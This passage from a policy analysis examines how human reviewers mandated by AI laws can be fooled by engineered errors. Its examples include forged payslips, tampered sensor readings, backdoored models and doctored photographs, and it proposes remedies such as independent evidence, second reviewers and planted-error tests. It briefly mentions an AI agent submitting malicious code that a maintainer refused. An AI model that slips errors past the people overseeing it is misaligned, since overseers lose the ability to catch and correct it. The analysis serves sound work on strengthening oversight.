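The claim that mandates give no protection requires much stronger assumptions. Noticing errors would have to be the only way mandates protect people, but they can also protect through delay, deterrence and warnings from outside. Every error would have to go unnoticed by the reviewer, the people who monitor totals and the people who handle complaints. Every attacker would also have to be able to hide the errors every time.

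One reviewer catching one engineered error is enough to refute the claim that reviewers can never detect such errors, and an open-source maintainer did so by refusing an AI agent's malicious code. Legal proof requirements make no difference to this claim, because if it were true, a duty to test reviewers would only confirm it.

Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, comes closer to opposing the mandates themselves, but on other grounds. She contrasts the evidence that automation works well in fields such as health care, transport and finance with lawmakers' tendency to require a human in the loop. Her argument starts from how well automated systems perform in general, which has little bearing on engineered errors.

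### When a mandate could do harm

The claim that mandates do harm holds only if organisations drop or neglect other precautions because they have a reviewer, a premise missing from the original argument. Green's charge of false security suggests how this might happen. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Andrews quotes Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economic institute ZEW, who complains that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea" and think they no longer have to worry about AI once a person looks over it.

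Green's best evidence concerns decisions to adopt a system. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use a risk assessment tool called COMPAS in sentencing because they kept their discretion, even though the court doubted the tool's accuracy and fairness. Austria's public employment service promoted an algorithm as objective and precise, then answered criticism by calling it a mere "second opinion" for staff to review. These cases show that human review can help an institution justify a questionable system, but not that institutions with reviewers spend less on security.

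Even if some offices cancel other checks because they have reviewers, the mandate does harm overall only if those checks would have stopped more errors than the reviewers do. Suppose that reviewers in the benefits office stop 10 of the 50 engineered errors, and that the office therefore cancels a check that would have stopped 20 different ones. It now stops 10 errors instead of 20. But if only one office in four cancels the check, the mandate still leads the average office to stop five more errors. At that rate, the mandate would do harm on average only if the cancelled check would have stopped more than 40 of the 50. Nobody seems to know the real figures, and they probably differ between a bank with a security department and a small public office that relies on its supplier.

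The harm to reviewers is easier to document. Green reports that after a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the companies behind the system and the city's police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators had been careless, but their superiors had chosen to use such a system. A reviewer deceived by an attacker could be blamed in the same way, with much less justification.

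Green proposes "institutional oversight" rather than letting algorithms decide alone. This would move the burden of proof to the agency that wants to use the system. The agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. Researchers would test in a laboratory how people use the algorithm, first with members of the public and then with the officials who would use it. The agency would also have to plan how to monitor the oversight afterwards. It could start using the algorithm only after the public or an elected body had reviewed and approved its report.

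Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology. Under a 2018 ordinance, city departments must report on a technology's proposed uses and effects and get the city council's approval before using it.

Institutional oversight would replace the assumption that reviewers are effective with evidence of how well they perform. For the benefits office, its value against attackers would depend on which errors the laboratory tests included. A report showing that officials catch 80 per cent of accidental mistakes could create a false sense of security about forged payslips. Publishing the results might also show fraudsters which errors reviewers tend to miss, a problem Green did not have to consider for ordinary errors. The agency could give the detailed results to an independent auditor and publish only a summary, but the public would then have to trust the auditor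 about the errors that reviewers are most likely to miss.

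## Independent evidence, second reviewers and planted-error tests

Laboratory tests like those Green proposes could show how many errors reviewers catch, but they would not help a reviewer whose only information about a claim comes from the attacker. That reviewer needs independent evidence that has not passed through the AI system or the attacker.

### What the attacker could not alter

Whether a piece of evidence is independent depends on the attack. The original scan of a payslip is independent of the model, so a reviewer can use it to detect a backdoor or a misread income, but not a forged payslip. An office choosing what to show its reviewers therefore has to ask who could have changed each item on the screen.

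The doctor who oversees the insulin pump in AESIA's guide checks each proposed dose against the patient's blood values, but the system collects those values itself. If someone tampers with the readings, the dose will match the values, but both will be wrong. A finger-prick test with a separate meter would be independent evidence, because the attacker would have to tamper with the meter too.

Small details can undermine the independence of evidence. A reviewer who doubts a payslip and rings the number printed on it will speak to whoever the claimant chose, so the number has to come from somewhere else, such as a business directory. A tax register is harder to influence, but it contains what employers report, and a sham company can be used to report false wages. Independence is a matter of degree, and one way to judge it is by what else an attacker would have to do. Registering a company, for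 example, costs more and leaves more traces than editing a document. California's rules require reviewers to consider other relevant information but do not require them to ask where it came from.

### Three reviewers in the benefits office

Suppose that the 50 engineered errors in the benefits office consist of 20 altered scans and 30 well-forged payslips, and that three reviewers check the cases separately. The first sees only the system's recommendation. The second also opens the submitted file and, as before, catches 18 of the 20 altered scans. The third checks the claimed income with the employer or a tax register, and misses one false income in ten because a record is out of date or the employer is a sham. These figures are invented.

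| What the reviewer relies on | Altered scans caught, out of 20 | Forged payslips caught, out of 30 | Total, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recommendation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The submitted file | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| The employer or a register | 18 | 27 | 45 |

All three could be equally careful, and all three could satisfy a rule that only asks for training, time and authority.

An obvious objection to confirming every claimant's income independently is the staff time it would take. At 12 minutes a claim, the office spends 2,000 hours a month reviewing 10,000 claims. Another 15 minutes per claim to confirm income would add 2,500 hours. Automatic comparison with a register would take much less staff time, but register entries can be out of date. If 2 per cent of honest claimants have an outdated entry, about 200 of them would face questions every month. Contacting employers also tells them that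 an employee has applied for benefits, and the office needs a legal basis for sharing that.

Reviewers could instead confirm the income in a random sample of 1,000 claims, which would cut the extra work to 250 hours. Each forged payslip would then have a 9 per cent chance of discovery, so the office would expect to stop fewer than three of the 30. But the chance of discovering at least one would be about 94 per cent, and one confirmed forgery can lead an investigator to others that share its employer or layout. These odds hold only if claimants can't predict which claims the sample will include.

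Independent evidence is less useful for checking predictions. A loan officer can confirm an applicant's income and past defaults with outside sources, but no register contains the correct probability that the person will repay. A second model, built by a different supplier from different data, might give a very different score if someone had tampered with only one of the two, but neither model would detect a forged payslip.

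### Two reviewers with the same file

Many organisations respond to a serious risk by adding a second pair of eyes. How much this helps depends on whether the two people tend to miss the same errors. Suppose each reviewer misses a share *m* of the engineered errors. If their misses are unrelated, both miss *m*² of them. If their misses have a correlation of *r*, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *r* · *m*(1 − *m*)

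When *r* is 0, the second term disappears. When *r* is 1, the formula reduces to *m*, because the second reviewer misses exactly what the first one missed. If each reviewer misses 30 per cent of errors, both miss the same 9 per cent at *r* = 0, about 26 per cent at *r* = 0.8 and 30 per cent at *r* = 1.

*r* can be high even when reviewers don't confer. Suppose two reviewers rely on the submitted file and never discuss a claim, and each misses 2 of the 20 altered scans at random and all 30 forged payslips, which is 32 of the 50 errors, or 64 per cent. Just over 30 errors get past both, because both miss every forgery and occasionally the same altered scan. If their misses were unrelated, about 20 would. The correlation is about 0.84, and it comes entirely from the evidence they share. Employing the second reviewer stops fewer than two extra errors a month.

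If the second reviewer instead checks incomes against a register, about three errors get past both reviewers. Most of the improvement comes from the register, since the second reviewer working alone would let through five.

Other causes of correlation are easier to remove. A reviewer who sees a colleague's signature may check less carefully, so the office can hide the earlier decision. It can also give the two reviewers different tasks, such as comparing scans and confirming employers, which can make the correlation negative. If each reviewer misses 30 per cent of errors, the correlation could in theory fall to about −0.43, and no error would then escape both.

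A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10 per cent of correct approvals, independently of the other, and either can block a claim, together they will hold up 19 per cent of correct approvals.

### What "separately verified" adds

Article 14(5) of the AI Act, as the European Commission reproduces it, requires two people to have "separately verified" a remote biometric match before anyone acts on it. "Separately" most naturally means that each reaches their own judgement, so an officer who countersigns a colleague's decision would not comply. This prevents one reviewer from copying the other's mistake, but both could still make the same mistake because they look at the same pictures.

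Suppose someone replaces a photograph in a police database so that the system matches an innocent person to a wanted one. The two officers checking the match both compare the camera image with the false photograph and see a good likeness, so if one misses the error, the other almost certainly will too. The experiments on morphed photographs suggest that looking harder would not help much, but fingerprints or an older photograph from another authority could.

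The rule also does not cover missed matches. If a person disguises their face so that the system fails to recognise them, there is no identification for anyone to verify.

The draft Act gave no reason why two overseers should be better than one. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, legal scholar Laux (2023) suggested that the rule could guard against people with bad incentives, since a second person makes it harder for one dishonest or careless official to decide alone. If the aim was better judgement, he thought the law should add a third person, because two are almost always too few to gain accuracy by pooling their views.

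Whether he is right depends on which mistakes matter most. Suppose that each officer, deciding independently, accepts 30 per cent of false matches and rejects 10 per cent of correct ones. Two officers who must agree will accept 9 per cent of the false matches and reject 19 per cent of the correct ones. Three officers who vote by majority will accept about 22 per cent of the false matches and reject about 3 per cent of the correct ones. Three are more accurate if most matches are genuine, but two are better at stopping false matches, which was the concern in the final Act's recital. If all the officers look at the same doctored photograph, both arrangements will accept nearly as many false matches as one officer would.

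Passport checks fall outside the rule because, like a benefits office's selfie checks, they only confirm a claimed identity. Point 1(a) of Annex III, which sets the rule's scope, excludes systems with that sole purpose. Annex III's entry on migration and border control also excludes the verification of travel documents, so an airport gate that compares travellers' faces with their passports may not be high-risk at all. This matters less for a morphed passport than it seems, because a second officer would probably accept the morph too. One officer with the holder's previous passport photograph might reject it.

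### Fictional threats at the airport

Airports have tested their security screeners with planted errors for many years. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains the method. Software merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb with the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener inspects the bag as usual, and the software records whether they spotted the fictional threat.

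Planting fake threats makes threats less rare, which should reduce people's tendency to miss rare things. It also tells screeners how they are doing, which they would otherwise hardly ever learn because real bombs almost never turn up, and it gives the airport a hit rate for each person. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate to get more training and pass a test before they return to the X-ray machine.

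The software can plant these errors in live work because a fictional bomb endangers nobody. AESIA feared that live tests would cause real mistakes. A benefits office could avoid them if its software intercepted each planted claim after the reviewer signed it and before any payment. A hospital could not safely send false insulin doses to patients, so it would have to make do with exercises.

At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88 per cent of the fictional threats, similar to the rates of about 80 to 90 per cent in earlier studies. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 of the threat images, 34 per cent were judged unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others, such as a gun on top of a small purse, were in places where no terrorist would hide them. Of the images in which the threat lay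 among loose items in a tray, 65 per cent were unrealistic, compared with 8 per cent of those in which it was inside a bag.

Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how well screeners would detect real threats. They still consider it useful for comparing people, because screeners who do better on the planted images also do better on a separate certification test.

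Undercover tests in the United States, in which screeners missed more than 95 per cent of banned items, suggest how large the overstatement could be. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *Johnson Touts Improvements at TSA, But Problems Persist*, government staff carried mock explosives and weapons through checkpoints at dozens of airports. The two results are not directly comparable, because they come from different countries and the undercover tests covered the whole checkpoint rather than the X-ray image alone. The government retrained the entire workforce, and Good Morning America later reported that screeners did better in new tests, although lawmakers still called the results poor.

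### What 59 correct answers show

A planted-error test can give a limited statistical guarantee. Suppose a reviewer in the benefits office catches all 59 planted errors. If the reviewer's true miss rate were 5 per cent, the chance of this would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8 per cent, and it would be even lower if the miss rate were higher. The office can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the reviewer misses at most about 5 per cent of errors like these.

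A reviewer must catch all of 59 planted errors to show a miss rate of at most 5 per cent, and all of 299 to show a rate of at most 1 per cent. If the reviewer misses one error, the office needs 93 planted errors to support the 5 per cent claim.

Giving 59 planted claims to each of twelve reviewers would add 708 claims, which at 12 minutes each would take about 142 hours, or 7 per cent of a month's review work. The office would have to spread them out. If one claim in 50 is planted, each reviewer sees about 17 a month and needs three and a half months to reach 59. Pooling 59 claims across all twelve reviewers would take less time, but it would measure only the office's average, which could hide one reviewer who approves everything.

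The test also needs a false-alarm rate. Airports' standard reports list the hit rate alongside the rate of alarms on images without a planted threat, according to CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss aviation security research centre. At an airport, nearly all those alarms are false. In the benefits office, some rejected claims without planted errors would contain real ones, so somebody would have to recheck those claims before counting the rejections against the reviewer.

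The most important limit is that the guarantee covers only errors like those in the test. Suppose all 59 planted errors are altered scans, and the reviewer passes but cannot detect forged payslips. In a month with 20 altered scans and 30 forged payslips, that reviewer will miss at least 30 of the 50 errors, a miss rate of at least 60 per cent. The statistics are valid only if the planted errors are a random sample of those the reviewer will face, and an attacker who knows about the test has a strong reason to use a different kind.

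### Reviewers who recognise the tests

People who can tell which cases are planted will do well on the test but no better on real cases. Riz à Porta and colleagues raise this danger for airports, where screeners might start looking for flaws in the projected images instead of for weapons. They suggest making complete images of a bag and its threat in advance so that someone can check their quality. This works only where screeners can't see the real bag and notice that it looks different.

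Benefits reviewers rarely meet claimants, so an office could use complete invented files in this way. The files would need variety, since reviewers would soon recognise an invented employer that appeared in every planted claim. Convincing errors are also harder to plant when reviewers have better independent evidence. A reviewer who looked up the invented claimant in the tax register would find no record and would reject the claim for a reason unrelated to the planted error. To test this reviewer fairly, the office would need the cooperation of the people who run the register, or would have to alter copies of genuine old claims.

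Recognisable tests can still be useful, because a reviewer who expects a few planted claims a week has a reason to open scans they might otherwise skip. But this protects against real attacks only if opening the scans exposes those attacks as well as the planted claims.

### Attacks that nobody thought to plant

Test designers have to guess what attackers will do. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening, had two offices that conducted undercover tests. One based its tests on the agency's risk assessments, while the other essentially used its "professional judgment", according to Defense Daily. *Aviation Security*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, called for TSA to conduct more tests based on risk.

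Risk assessments still look mostly at known threats. Aviation rules partly deal with this by letting screeners train on the images that staff miss most often and on images of recently captured threat articles. A benefits office could likewise add every confirmed fraud to its test. It could also pay outsiders to invent new frauds, which is closer to what an attacker does. Both measures would shorten the period in which a new method works, but a 95 per cent confidence figure would still not cover attacks that nobody has yet imagined, so a sensible certificate would list the kinds of error that the test included.

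### Writing tests into the law

Aviation law already provides for planted-error tests and is more detailed than the AI Act. For screeners who train on projected images at work, the UK's retained version of the EU rules requires a library of at least 6,000 images showing at least 1,500 different threat articles. The UK Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library software* page lists the library approved for use on screening equipment. Under EU rules, screeners of cabin baggage should normally not review images for more than 20 minutes without a break of at least ten minutes, a kind of limit that Article 26 of the AI Act does not set. CASRA describes the 20-minute limit as up for debate.

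Planted-error tests are easier to prescribe in aviation, because authorities can list prohibited articles and a gun looks roughly the same in every airport. AI systems handle everything from job applications to insulin doses, so one law could hardly prescribe a library of planted errors for them all, though a technical standard for a particular use might.

The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, written before the Act was adopted, proposed randomised controlled trials as part of the conformity assessment that high-risk systems must pass before sale. It argued that nobody should use a system in its current form if the trials showed that human oversight could not prevent its biases. Lawmakers did not adopt this proposal. It addressed bias and poor advice, but the same trials could include engineered errors.

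A trial before sale can't reproduce the backlog or the managers of every office that buys the system, so the provider could supply the test and each deployer could run it, as AESIA suggests for its forced errors. The penalty of withdrawing the AI system also achieves little if reviewers fail to spot forged payslips, because a clerk working without it would accept the same forgeries.

Laux's proposal is broader and starts from how institutions earn trust. He borrows from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies create trust by building distrust into their institutions, for instance through regular elections and independent courts. Laux applies this "institutionalised distrust" to the people who oversee AI and derives six principles:

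- justification, which includes evidence from tests that the overseers can do the job;
- periodical mandates, such as rotating auditors so that they don't become dependent on the companies they audit;
- collective decisions;
- limited competence of institutions, so that oversight bodies check each other;
- justiciability and accountability, including appeals and possibly liability for overseers;
- transparency about how oversight works and how well the overseers perform.

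He accepted that the principles can conflict, since frequently rotated auditors have less time to become good at auditing. He thought that reading a duty to test overseers into the draft Act would go too far, and wanted technical standards to make organisations disclose how their overseers perform.

Planted errors would suit the principle of justification, though Laux doesn't propose them specifically. This is because they come with a known right answer, which he warns is often missing when judging whether a decision is fair.

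His principles target overseers who lack competence or have the wrong incentives. Against an attacker, the distrust would have to extend to the evidence, because even a well-trained, incorruptible reviewer can approve a good forgery. Transparency about detailed results, such as those from the laboratory tests that Green proposes, could also help attackers.

A legal duty to test also does little good if nobody uses the results. In 2016, GAO found that some US airports had not reported screener test data for 2009 to 2014, although TSA policy required it. TSA officials said they did not systematically analyse the results for national trends. According to GAO, the reasons included incompatible software and the lack of automatic uploading.

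An office's response to a bad test result should depend on which errors its reviewers missed. If they missed altered scans, the provider can put the scan next to the extracted figure, and the office can allow more time to compare them. If they missed forged payslips, retraining will probably change little, and the money is better spent on access to the tax register.
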